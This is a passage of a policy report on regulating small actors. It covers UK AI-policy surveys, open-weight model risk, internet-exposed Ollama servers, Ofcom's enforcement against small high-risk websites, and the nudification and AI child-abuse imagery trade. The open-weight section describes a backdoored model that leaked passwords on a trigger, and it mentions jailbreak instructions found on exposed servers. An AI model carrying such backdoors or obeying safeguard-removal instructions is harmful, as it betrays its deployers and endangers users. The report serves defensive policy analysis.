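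Firms do not break the law by lacking an AI policy. The most common use of AI was looking up information, and a plumber who asks a chatbot about boiler parts has little need for a written policy. The figures for automated decisions, which software makes without human involvement, are more worrying. Among AI users, 5% of sole traders and 8% of large businesses said they used software this way. Sole traders are more than half as likely as large businesses to automate decisions, but only about a twentieth as likely to have a formal AI policy.

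Even these figures are unreliable, because many small organisations do not know what counts as AI. The ICO's researchers followed up their 2025 survey with 20 interviews about AI, automated decisions and other technologies, and found that organisations had often reported using something they did not use, or did not use on personal data. DSIT and the Home Office found that 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools, and a further 45% said AI was not relevant to their organisation. The adoption figure was about twice as high in the government's business data survey, which counted free tools and use for any purpose. An owner who uses a free chatbot every day may not think of the firm as having adopted AI, and is then unlikely to look up a deployer's duties.

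The EU AI Act covers UK firms only in some cases, such as when they sell AI systems in the EU, so the business data survey measures general preparedness rather than readiness for the Act. Among AI users, 53% had heard of official guidance on AI regulation, but only 19% of those found it clear. By comparison, 46% of businesses that handle personal data found the ICO's data protection guidance clear. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, which leaves time to improve the guidance. Time alone probably won't be enough, since a quarter of organisations still hadn't heard of the data protection duty to register more than six years after the GDPR took effect.

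### Safety work that moves to the deployer

When a small firm uses a closed model through the developer's service, the developer does a good deal of safety work, such as filtering, monitoring and fixing problems. A firm that downloads an open-weight model often gets only the files, and has to do this work itself or go without.

Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on these tasks in October 2026. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, and Markovic (2026) describes its contents in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. According to the guidance, open and closed models share many of the same risks, and the main difference is who provides the controls. Both companies have an interest in the subject because they sell products to firms that run AI, but this basic point does not depend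 on their motives.

The deployer's first task is to check that the downloaded model is the one the developer published. Someone may have altered it after publication, perhaps weakening its safeguards without affecting its performance. Testing the model's answers cannot rule out tampering, because a hidden fault may appear only in response to a particular trigger. Markovic reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery built such a model from a public dataset, an open base model and a rented processor, and that the model disclosed a software project's passwords when triggered. The guidance recommends checking for a digital signature from the original developer, and recording an open risk if there is no signature.

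The deployer then has to add filters and monitoring, and decide who may use the system. It may also carry more of the legal risk. According to the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), many AI services promise to cover a customer's losses if the output is, for instance, inaccurate or discriminatory, but firms that host open models themselves may not have this protection. Cooley advises these firms to have people review the output and to keep records.

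A large bank can assign a team to comply with these rules. In the smallest businesses surveyed by DSIT and the Home Office, an IT specialist was in charge of security in about 3% of cases, and more often it was the owner or chief executive. Only 12% of those businesses review the risks from their suppliers, so probably few of them check the signature on a free model. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, writes that many organisations choose open models for their low cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks. These models keep data private only if the organisation can secure its own server.

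### Model servers left open to the internet

Many people and organisations fail to secure the open-weight models they run. Ollama, a free program for running these models, by default accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes a joint search with the internet-scanning company Censys for Ollama servers that outsiders could reach. SentinelLABS is the research arm of a security company, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it explains in some detail what it counted.

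Over 293 days the researchers recorded 175,108 servers in 130 countries, nearly a third of them in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. The total overstates how many were open at any one time. The scan found 36% of the servers only once, and some of these may be repeat counts of the same machine, because scans commonly identify computers by internet address and the addresses of home connections often change. A core of about 23,000 servers, or 13%, is a better measure of the lasting problem, because each appeared more than 100 times and together they accounted for about three-quarters of all sightings.

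The owners of the servers are harder to identify. One classification placed 56% of the servers on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. Another placed about a third on telecom and residential networks and another third with the largest cloud companies. Between 16% and 19% could not be classified, depending on the method. These categories don't show the size of the owner, because a home connection might belong to a hobbyist, a freelance accountant or a bank employee, and a start-up can rent the same cloud servers as a multinational. The scan is evidence that many owners are careless, but it can't be used to count the small firms among them.

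Strangers could use an open server to write spam or fraudulent messages at the owner's expense. If the owner has connected the model to internal documents, strangers could ask it for their contents. They could also send traffic through a home connection so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. SentinelLABS is most concerned about servers that can operate other software, and 48% advertised that ability. A server can advertise it without being connected to any other software, so the number of truly dangerous servers may be much lower. At least 201 servers, about one in 900, carried standard instructions that remove a model's safeguards. The scan did not count how often anyone misused the open servers.

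Most servers also ran models from the same few families, mainly Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and nearly half used the same compressed format. One flaw could therefore affect thousands of them at once. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion", meaning responsibility is spread across thousands of owners who all depend on a handful of developers.

Owners of open servers face almost no expected penalty, partly because the law is lenient and partly because an authority that found such a server would often struggle to identify its owner. A higher maximum fine would not make the owner easier to identify.

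### Ignorance, lack of staff or weak penalties

Low compliance among careless firms has three likely causes, each with a different remedy. Firms that don't know a rule need to be told about it. Firms that know the rule but lack the skill or time to follow it need practical help or a simpler rule. Only firms that know the rule and could comply but choose not to will respond mainly to a higher expected penalty.

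Registration with the ICO shows the difference between organisations that know about a rule but don't comply and those that don't know about it. The law firm Briffa's *ICO Fees and GDPR Fines for Small Businesses and Sole Traders* lists the fixed penalties for not paying the registration fee as £400 for micro-organisations, £600 for small and medium ones and £4,000 for large ones. If the penalty were £4,000 for everyone, the 7% of organisations that knew about the duty and hadn't registered would have a stronger reason to do so. The 25% that had never heard of it would carry on as before, unless they heard about the higher penalty.

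Knowledge and compliance are correlated. In the business data survey, 54% of AI users that understood the official guidance had a formal or informal AI policy, compared with 7% of those that were unaware of it. But large businesses are more likely both to understand guidance and to write policies, so size could explain much of the correlation.

Businesses often see cyber security guidance without acting on it. DSIT and the Home Office found that 58% of businesses remembered seeing government guidance or a campaign on the subject. Of these, 38% changed something as a result and 46% did nothing, up from 39% a year earlier. The smallest firms were less likely to act than medium-sized ones (36% against 49%). Some of the businesses that did nothing may already have had good protection, but others probably could not put general advice into practice. Smaller businesses told interviewers that the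 guidance seemed to be written for larger systems than theirs.

UK government research on high-risk uses of data found that smaller businesses lacked the specialists that larger ones had, although firms of every size tended to know something about the ICO's guidance. In the ICO's survey, 35% of organisations said they lacked the expertise to understand their legal duties.

Regulators have mostly responded with more advice. In August 2026 the ICO's *Boost your business fitness* offered small firms free online training. But small firms are hard to reach, since almost half of the sole traders that had heard of the ICO used none of its materials. For the ICO's *Data Controller Study 2026*, researchers interviewed 20 sole traders and micro-organisations that had not heard of the regulator, to find out what barriers they faced. *Data Protection Authorities and their Awareness-raising Duties under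 the GDPR* argued in 2020 that authorities should work through trade associations, which understand their members' needs better. The STAR II project's *SMEs and the GDPR*, based partly on interviews with such associations, considered a helpline and a handbook. IT contractors may be a better channel for advice on security and AI, because 64% of firms with 10 to 49 staff already pay an outside company for cyber security.

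Small firms also respond to consequences they can foresee. The share of firms with 10 to 49 staff that hold Cyber Essentials rose from 5% to 12% in a year. Over the same period, the share of large businesses that require some security certificate from their suppliers rose from 21% to 41%. One small technology company told interviewers that it was looking into Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it", and others needed it to get affordable insurance. For a firm without the certificate, losing a contract works like an almost certain penalty. This supports the view that consequences matter, but customers also tell suppliers exactly what to do, so deterrence does not explain the whole effect.

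It is also hard to tell which part of an inspection improves compliance. In a single visit, an inspector explains the rule, points out what to fix and poses a threat of punishment. Any of the three could have caused the fall in injuries after random inspections in California. Stafford's study of advice to hazardous waste producers also leaves it unclear how much adding a threat would help.

A regulator could separate the causes of non-compliance with a fairly cheap experiment. Suppose the ICO identifies 4,000 small firms that should have registered and divides them at random into four equal groups. The first group gets no contact, the second gets a letter explaining the duty, the third gets the same letter with a warning about the £400 penalty, and the fourth gets the plain letter and a call from someone who helps the firm register. Suppose also that after six months, registration has reached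 5%, 30%, 35% and 50% respectively. The plain letter would have added 25 percentage points. Compared with that letter alone, the warning would have added 5 points and the call 20, which would suggest that leniency was a minor cause. If the third group had reached 70%, leniency would be a major cause. With 1,000 firms in each group, even the warning's 5-point effect would be unlikely to arise by chance.

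Registration suits such a test because the regulator can see whether firms have registered without relying on their own reports, although registering is much easier than testing an AI system. Exposed model servers would allow a harder test whose results can also be checked directly. Internet providers could send the owners of randomly chosen servers either a plain explanation or a warning that the provider will cut off their connection. A second scan would then show which servers were no longer exposed.

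## How the UK regulator pursued small, high-risk websites

Advice works less well on small websites that don't want to obey the law, and in the United Kingdom the communications regulator, Ofcom, is responsible for finding them. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services where people can see what other users post, wherever the operator lives. Since March 2025 these services have had to assess and reduce the risk from illegal content. Since 25 July 2025 those that allow pornography have also had to keep children out with effective age checks, such as matching a face to a photo ID, rather than just asking visitors to tick a box.

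The Act does not lower the maximum fine for small firms. Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision* (2026) against the operator of fapello.com, a pornography site, sets out the limit as £18 million or 10% of the provider's worldwide revenue from the service, whichever is greater. A site with revenue of £1 million could therefore be fined up to 18 times its revenue. Under the EU AI Act, a firm with €1 million in turnover could be fined at most €70,000. If harmful activity moved towards small actors mainly because of low caps, the British regime should have largely avoided the problem.

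### The dispute over small but risky services

Every service in scope has basic safety duties, but some of the heaviest duties, such as enforcing their own terms consistently and giving adults tools to control what they see, apply only to "Category 1" services, which ministers define in regulations. While the Act was still a bill, Parliament changed it so that ministers could include a service in this category for its features, whatever its size. The government's regulations nevertheless set a minimum of 7 million UK users a month, which excludes every small site.

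Suicide-prevention charities, including Samaritans, objected that a forum with a few thousand members can be deadlier than a network with millions, and that Parliament had changed the bill with such forums in mind. The government replied that nobody had found a workable test. A site's features are a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because a forum that encourages suicide and one about gardening may both have anonymous accounts, private messages and open registration. A rule without a minimum size would have imposed the heaviest duties on a great many harmless sites.

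The government was right about features, but a test based on evidence about individual services would have avoided the difficulty. The Act requires general thresholds, so it did not provide for such a test. Category 1 would probably not have achieved much against the worst sites either. A duty to enforce its own terms means little to a forum whose owner pins suicide guides to the top of the page, and such a forum is already breaking the basic duties.

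Ofcom chose instead to look for dangerous small services itself. Its chief executive, Dawes (2024), wrote to the technology secretary in September 2024 describing a supervision taskforce for "small but risky" services, working through themes such as child sexual abuse material, terrorism and offences against women and girls. A separate triage team would use complaints, outside reports and Ofcom's own research to look for new problems on services it did not already supervise. Ofcom would try persuasion where that was the quickest way to protect people, and would move to rapid enforcement where a service refused to engage or openly welcomed illegal behaviour.

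The safety codes also depend on risk more than size. Dawes gave the example of file-sharing services, which offenders use to distribute images of child abuse. Even services with few users would have to compare uploads with a database of known abuse images, a technique called hash matching.

Ofcom has far more people for this work than Europe's AI regulators have. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October 2026 that it had taken on 450 staff for online safety, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). They still can't check every service, so Ofcom has to choose its targets by the number of users and the danger they face. It estimates that the Act may cover many hundreds of thousands of adult services, and in November 2025 it had 76 sites and apps under investigation.

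### Fines imposed and fines collected

Ofcom imposed these fines between October 2025 and September 2026:

| Provider | Service | Date | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | Message board | October 2025 and first half of 2026 | £540,000 |
| Itai Tech | Nudification site | November 2025 | £55,000 |
| AVS Group | Pornography | December 2025 | £1,050,000 |
| Im.ge | File sharing | December 2025 | £20,000 |
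| Kick Online Entertainment | Pornography | Early 2026 | £800,000 |
| 8579 LLC | Pornography | February 2026 | £1,400,000 |
| Unnamed provider | Suicide forum | May 2026 | £950,000 |
| Youngtek Solutions | Pornography | May 2026 | £600,000 |
| First Time Videos | Pornography | By June 2026 | £80,000 |
| Unnamed individual | Fapello.com | July 2026 | £630,000 |
| Unnamed provider | Xgroovy.com | September 2026 | £730,000 |

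In most cases, Ofcom issued one fine for the safety failure and a smaller one for ignoring its questions. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications fined 8579 LLC GBP 1.4 million* records the largest total, which combined £1.35 million for missing age checks with £50,000 for ignoring Ofcom's questions. The smallest, £20,000, was only for unanswered questions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications fined Im.ge GBP 20’000*.

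Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply dated 18 August, reports that Ofcom fined nine companies a total of £6.1 million from April 2025 to June 2026, not counting daily penalties. The companies were based abroad or did not state where they were based. The table's entries for those months add up to about £5.5 million, so the table probably omits some penalties.

Ofcom has collected very little of this money. Early in 2026 the radio station LBC reported that Ofcom had received £55,000, all from Itai Tech, out of more than £3 million in fines, though some of the other fines were not yet due (Hoddinott and Storey, in *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*). By 6 October Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth over £7 million, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Two providers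 had paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total.

Griffiths did not name the two payers. Subtracting Itai Tech's £55,000 from the £135,000 leaves £80,000. Ofcom had fined First Time Videos that amount, according to the regulator's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026), so that company is very probably the other payer.

Ofcom says the law forbids it to disclose information about a particular business without that business's consent. In August it cited this rule in refusing to release even combined totals for payments and debts, although the requester had offered to accept broad bands. Seven weeks later it gave the Lords committee a combined total.

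Ofcom's *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026, p. 17) shows £1.112 million in "Online Safety" penalties received in 2025–26 and £1.875 million the year before. These sums can't all be fines under the Act if Ofcom had collected only £135,000 in such fines by October 2026. They almost certainly include fines under older rules for video-sharing platforms. The 2024–25 figure equals Ofcom's July 2024 fine on TikTok, and a £1.05 million fine in March 2025 on the British company behind OnlyFans would account for most of the 2025–26 figure, so large companies with a British presence apparently paid.

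Griffiths attributes the difference to where a company's assets are. If they are in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, it has to find the owners and their assets abroad, and a foreign court has to recognise the British judgment. Some operators have deliberately registered in places that require little information from companies. Most of Ofcom's early targets were small, high-risk services based overseas, where fines are hardest to collect.

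Ofcom was also slow to pursue the debts. On 9 July, it stated in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it had not begun recovery proceedings in any court and had no policy or procedure for recovering these fines. By then the AVS fine was seven months old. Later that month Ofcom reported that it had started work on recovering every overdue fine. Some deterrence was therefore lost because of Ofcom's own priorities, but starting sooner would not have given it assets to seize.

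Ofcom's enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, told LBC that Ofcom measures success by outcomes, not by the amount it recovers. Ofcom's record is better on that measure. AVS had added age checks without paying, and Youngtek added them too, as Ofcom (2026) announced with the fine. According to the political site Guido Fawkes, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), Dawes told MPs on 20 October that four of the nine providers that had not paid had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. The other two had presumably complied, which would mean that six of the nine changed their behaviour without paying.

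### Itai Tech

Itai Tech ran the nudification site Undress.cc, so it is one of the firms that are harmful by design. On 20 November 2025, Ofcom (2025) fined it £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for not answering a formal request for information. The company had blocked visitors with UK IP addresses shortly after the investigation began, and Ofcom took that into account when setting the fine.

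The case went well by the standards of this regime, as Itai Tech left the British market and paid the penalty. But Ofcom penalised it for letting children see pornography, not for making fake nudes of people without their consent. If the firm had installed good age checks, it would have met the duty that Ofcom enforced and could have kept selling the same product to adults.

Blocking British visitors also protects people less well from this product than from ordinary pornography. A block can keep British children from seeing a pornography site, but it does not protect a British woman if someone in another country uploads her photograph. People in Britain can also get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

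### The operator of fapello.com

Ofcom fined the operator of fapello.com £630,000 without knowing the operator's legal name. Ofcom wrote to the operator four times between April and early November 2025, before opening a case, and got no useful answer. On 19 November it sent notice of an investigation, which prompted the operator to ask two days later which age-checking service to use. Checks went live on 27 November.

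This is some evidence that deterrence works better than advice. Ignorance can't explain the delay, unless the operator never read the earlier emails, which went to published addresses. But it is only one case, and the notice also made clear that the rule applied to this site.

Ofcom then asked for the operator's name, worldwide revenue and other sites. On 13 January 2026, the day before the final deadline, the operator removed the age checks, blocked access from the UK and replied that the site was run by a private individual living abroad with "incidental" revenue, not by a company. Ofcom answered that where no organisation controls a service, the Act treats the individual in control as the provider. Ofcom never got the name, and in July it fined the operator £600,000 for the 125 days without age checks and £30,000 for the missing information, plus £200 a day for up to 60 days.

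Ofcom had no revenue figures, so it could not fit the fine to the operator's means. It noted that the site carried advertising and had roughly 650,000 to 850,000 British visitors a month. The fine would ruin an operator with £50,000, while one with £5 million could easily pay it, but an operator who stays anonymous can ignore it regardless of their means.

The expected-penalty model helps explain why such an operator would block the UK but not pay. If the chance of collection is about 2%, Ofcom's rate to date, the expected cost of a £630,000 fine is about £12,000. If the site earned two pence a month from each of 800,000 British visitors, leaving the UK would cost it £16,000 a month, more than the expected fine. The operator could have kept the adult visitors by leaving the age checks in place, so the block may have been a response to Ofcom's questions more than to the age rule.

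### 4chan and the American courts

4chan, an anonymous American message board, rejected Ofcom's authority. Ofcom opened an investigation in June 2025 and fined the site £20,000 that October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published confirmation decision against 4chan*. Further fines for lacking an adequate risk assessment, safety terms and age checks brought the total to £540,000 by June 2026, excluding daily penalties.

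The company sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. Its lawyer, Preston Byrne, argues that the resulting opinion shows Ofcom cannot enforce the Act in America, though he describes the relevant passages as *obiter dicta*, remarks that did not decide the case and do not bind later courts. They are still a bad sign for Ofcom, because a British fine on an American company with no British assets is hard to collect unless an American court will enforce it. Byrne adds that two bills before Congress would go further and let Americans sue foreign regulators that target them.

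Unlike fapello.com, 4chan has a publicly known operator. Its case shows that a regulator may be unable to collect a fine even when it knows who runs a small website.

### What a court can order

When fines fail, Ofcom can ask a British court for "business disruption measures", which are orders that can require payment firms to stop serving a site, search engines to remove it from results, app stores to drop its app, or internet providers to block access. Dawes wrote in 2024 that Ofcom would normally reserve these orders for the most serious cases.

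The first service Ofcom investigated under the Act was a suicide forum that the Molly Rose Foundation's *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000* links to at least 164 deaths in the UK. The provider tried several times to satisfy Ofcom by blocking British visitors, but the blocks were incomplete. LBC reported that Samaritans had found a mirror, a copy of the forum at another web address, that people in the UK could still open. In May 2026, thirteen months after opening the investigation, Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 and announced that it was preparing to seek a court order.

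The forum then closed a route that still let registered British users log in. On 20 July Ofcom (2026) concluded that the legal grounds for an order no longer existed, because a court can act only against a continuing breach. An unpaid fine is not enough by itself, and the Act does not allow a conditional order that would take effect if the forum reopened to British visitors. The fine remained unpaid and people with a VPN could still get in, but Ofcom considered its powers exhausted. It did achieve some of the same results informally. Major search engines removed links to the forum, and Ofcom told internet providers they could include suicide material in their content filters.

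In an October letter, Griffiths suggested how Parliament could strengthen these powers, but did not mention any order that a court had granted. Ofcom would like to be able to seek an order before a site reopens, or solely because a fine is unpaid. It also wants a lower standard of proof for urgent cases and confirmation that one order can cover later copies of a site.

Under the present law, a small operator abroad can break the rules until Ofcom investigates, then block UK visitors, ignore the fine and keep the income it has already earned. This works much like the cure period in Texas, though legislators did not intend it. An order blocking a site for non-payment would close part of the gap. It would have little effect on the operator of fapello.com, who has already given up British visitors, but it would seriously threaten an operator like AVS, which still wants them. Ofcom would have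 to use such orders carefully, because blocking a site that now checks ages could send its visitors to one that does not.

### Where the visitors went

The ten most popular adult sites had adopted age checks by late 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. Anyone who didn't want to show a passport or their face could look for a site without them. In November 2025 Ofcom opened investigations into five providers, including the operator of fapello.com, and said it had particularly considered user numbers, including significant rises in traffic since the age-check rules began. In the Fapello decision, Ofcom reasoned that the site may have drawn visitors away from law-abiding competitors because those visitors wanted to avoid age checks.

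This is risk migration in the strict sense, even though the law did not exempt small sites from age checks. Large sites had more to lose and complied first, which was enough to give smaller sites an advantage. American mortgage lending moved away from banks in a similar way.

Ofcom did not try to measure the shift, so its size is unknown. A large percentage rise at a small site can come from a small movement overall. For example, if 5% of a popular site's 10 million British visitors leave for a site that had 500,000 visitors, the small site's traffic doubles, while the other 95% stay and go through the age check.

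The Fapello figures don't show whether visitors came mainly to avoid age checks. If they did, their number should have fallen once checks began on 27 November, but it rose from 650,000–700,000 in November to 800,000–850,000 in December, the highest of the four months in the decision. The data may include people who saw the age check and left, though, and Ofcom made no finding on whether the checks worked.

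Displacement was more direct with file-sharing services. Redirects took visitors from services that Ofcom was investigating to another service, so they did not have to search for a replacement. Investigating one web address can achieve little if its operator has another ready. Partly for this reason, Ofcom has ordered pornography providers to list every pornography site they run. *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) describes such orders in two cases.

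Enforcement has had some effect despite displacement. Ofcom (2026) reported in September that several file-sharing services had adopted hash matching or blocked access from the UK, and that another was introducing hash matching. Each time a service does so, offenders have to find a new one and rebuild their links. Xgroovy.com, which Ofcom fined the same day, first added age checks and then blocked British visitors, as fapello.com had done.

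In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began. Movement to small sites could be one reason. Another is that children see much of this content on large social networks, which action against small websites would not affect.

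### The cost to harmless forums

The Act also covers hobby forums. A service is in scope if it has a "significant number" of British users, a phrase the Act does not define. Ofcom takes it to mean a number that matters in the context of the service, not necessarily a large one, and advises providers to err on the side of caution. A forum of 300 British model-railway enthusiasts could therefore qualify. The volunteer running it would have to assess the risk of illegal content, decide whether children can use the forum and keep written records. The volunteer would also be personally liable under the same rule as the anonymous individual behind fapello.com, with the same maximum penalty of £18 million.

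Some volunteers decided the risk was not worth taking. The operator of London Fixed Gear and Single Speed, a cycling forum, announced in December 2024 that the site would close before the first duties took effect. Other small sites announced closures or blocked British visitors, though some later found ways to stay open. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) lists the chilling effect on small, low-risk forums among the main complaints about the Act, along with the opposite complaint that enforcement is a "paper tiger".

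Both complaints can be true. An operator with no British assets and no public name can ignore the maximum fine, but a volunteer in Leeds with a house and a known address cannot. Because the volunteer earns nothing from the forum, even a tiny chance of ruin, or a few weekends of paperwork, may outweigh the pleasure of running it. A high maximum can therefore deter honest people more than the operators it was meant to deter.

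The enforcement record gives hobby forums little reason to expect a fine. The providers in the table ran pornography sites, a nudification service, a file-sharing site, a suicide forum and 4chan. Ofcom has also been lenient where it saw good faith. It closed its case against Trendio, which runs 11 adult sites, after the company showed that it had taken steps to comply by the deadline.

But a volunteer deciding whether to close in early 2025 had no such record to consult. Nobody has a reliable count of the forums that closed, or of how many would have closed anyway as their members moved to larger networks. The loss is real, but it is hard to weigh against fewer children on pornography sites or one less way into a suicide forum. Much of the loss was avoidable, because pursuing dangerous sites did not require frightening harmless ones. Parliament could set a low maximum fine for late or incomplete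 paperwork by small non-commercial forums and keep the £18 million limit for services that expose people to serious harm. Even without a new law, Ofcom could announce that it will warn such forums before fining them over paperwork.

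## Services that make fake nude images with open models

Itai Tech was one seller in a market with well over a hundred nudification websites. These firms are harmful by design, because their customers mostly want sexual images of people who have not consented. A service that required real consent would probably lose most of its business.

### How the business works

Until a few years ago, making a fake nude image usually meant swapping a face onto another body, which took considerable skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, links the growth of the trade in these images to diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn random noise into a picture.

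Commercial services typically build on a general-purpose open model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Someone adapts the model, often by training a small add-on rather than the whole model, and may publish the result for free. A seller can then run the adapted model on rented computers behind a simple web page, and may contribute little more than that page and the prices. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the other suppliers, including hosting companies, payment processors, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.

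When a service runs its own copy of an open model, the model's developer cannot cut off its access. There is little evidence about individual services, however. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that at least two leading sites send photos to a model they label Qwen, the name of an open-weight model from Alibaba, though the labels could be false.

Some sellers are merely careless. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found online guides to "undressing" people that recommended ordinary photo editors and face-swap tools, which seemed to lack safeguards. The makers of these tools may not have intended this use, and a warning might be enough to get them to add a filter.

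### How many services there are and what they earn

In March 2026, ISD researchers used search engines to find 181 websites where a visitor could upload a photo of a real person and get a sexual image or video. From December 2025 to March 2026, the sites together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had more than 9 million. The total probably counts someone who visited five sites five times. The list also includes general editing tools, whose visitors often have other purposes, but it leaves out bots on the messaging app Telegram.

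ISD compares this with a 2023 investigation by the research company Graphika, which counted 34 providers with more than 24 million unique visitors in one month. By these figures, the number of sites has grown fivefold and the number of visitors by about two-thirds. That would fit a business that is cheap to enter, but ISD and Graphika may have used different definitions.

Traffic to the leading sites is just as hard to compare over time. Indicator (2025), a publication that investigates digital deception, reported more than 10 million visits to ten of the top sites in October 2025, only 4% more than six months earlier. Mantzarlis, who writes for the same publication, gives more than 38 million visits to the ten most popular sites in October 2026. ISD's ten largest sites already had about 54 million visits a month in the winter between those dates, so much of the nearly fourfold difference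 between the two October figures probably comes from which sites each list includes rather than from growth.

Academic researchers have examined fewer sites in more depth. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Gibson and colleagues were the first to systematically audit the commercial services, covering 20 paid websites.

Most services give new users a few free images and then charge for more. ISD found typical prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per image for customers who buy credits, and $9.99 to $19.99 for a monthly subscription. Many services also pay commission to people who refer customers. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes one service that advertises $2.6 million in profits for these referrers, a figure Graphika could not verify.

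Total income depends mostly on how many visitors pay. If one in a thousand of the 40.1 million monthly visitors spent $10, the 181 sites would take in about $4.8 million a year. If one in a hundred did, they would take in $48 million, an average of about $266,000 per site. Even then, the typical service would be a very small firm, and its maximum fine under the EU's rules for SMEs would also be small.

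### The companies they rely on

Nearly all these small firms depend on large ones. In a July 2025 study of 85 services, Indicator inspected the sites' code and found that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Google's sign-in tool worked on 53. The pattern is similar for sites that publish fake sexual images. According to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), researchers at Lancaster University and Dartmouth College found 38 sites dedicated to such material, and the suppliers they identified most often were Cloudflare for hosting, Google for security certificates and Proton Mail for email.

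Payment is harder to trace. ISD detected Square on 39 of its 181 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but found no evidence that these companies knew what they were supporting. Its researchers followed payments on 28 sites and found card payments that passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a card company to recognise the merchant. At least four sites took Telegram Stars, a currency that customers can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

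Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that a service called Clothoff had disguised its sales as video game downloads. G2A, the marketplace involved, suspended the sellers and said it would report them to the authorities. Clothoff also belonged to a loose network of similar sites, so losing one payment route would not necessarily have stopped the other sites.

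Advertising accounts for a small share of visits. Of the 161 million visits that the ten largest sites examined by ISD received in three months, 52.5% were direct and 25% came from unpaid search results. Links on other websites accounted for 16%, social media for 3.6% and display advertising for 2.7%. YouTube sent about 1.8 million visitors, more than any other social platform, and X sent 1.3 million. But X accounted for more than 70% of the 410,592 mentions of such tools in a study covered by 404 Media, and many of the mentions were apparently automated. Repetitive spam probably attracts fewer customers than a video that recommends a particular service.

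The suppliers can sometimes act quickly. ISD easily found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer showed them. In November, three US senators were still questioning technology companies about the apps and their advertising, according to U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). These services depend on much larger companies to host and promote them, and some of those companies earn money from them, which complicates the idea that risk has moved to small actors.

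### Adapted models of real people

Hobbyists also publish models adapted to imitate one person. Researchers have identified nearly 35,000 of them on public sites since late 2022, according to ISD. The most detailed study is the Oxford Internet Institute's *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), which searched the model-sharing site Civitai for models that their creators had labelled as imitating a celebrity.

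Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 imitated identifiable women, one imitated a man and two imitated mixed groups. In December 2024, the last month in the study, users uploaded almost 2,400 new models of real people. One user had uploaded 975.

A model of an actor's face can also make a harmless film poster, so not every download leads to a sexual image. The count also misses models that people keep to themselves, which are more likely to imitate a classmate or a former partner. Still, the uploaded models let a seller with no technical staff offer a working product. Someone who shares a model for free has no turnover, so a small-business concession probably didn't influence their decision to share it.

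### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), published in January, reports that the charity confirmed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The IWF's later *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 3,443 and the total for images and videos at 8,029. Analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category.

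The increase has continued in 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 such images in the first half of the year, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Because the 40% compares six months with twelve, it understates the increase in the monthly rate, which was about 2.8 times that of 2025.

These figures count what analysts found, and one large collection can change a year's total. Such variation probably doesn't explain a rise from 13 videos to more than 3,400, especially since tools for making realistic video improved greatly over the same period. AI material remains a fairly small part of the IWF's work. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Independent, and a single report can cover many images.

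More children are also reporting fake images of themselves. A British service that helps under-18s get sexual images removed received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The figures cover any kind of editing and are based on what the children believed had happened.

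The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) says little publicly about which models offenders use. *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) quotes an offender, with the model's name removed, who praises one model for its lack of censorship and looks forward to adapted versions. The IWF also reports that offenders can train models further on photographs of real abuse, which harms the survivors again. Both findings suggest that offenders use open models, which anyone can adapt privately, but neither shows what share of images came from them.

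Users who make this material already risk prison in many countries. The British government has tried to penalise their suppliers too, introducing an offence in February 2025, under the Crime and Policing Bill, of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool for generating such images.

### The EU ban

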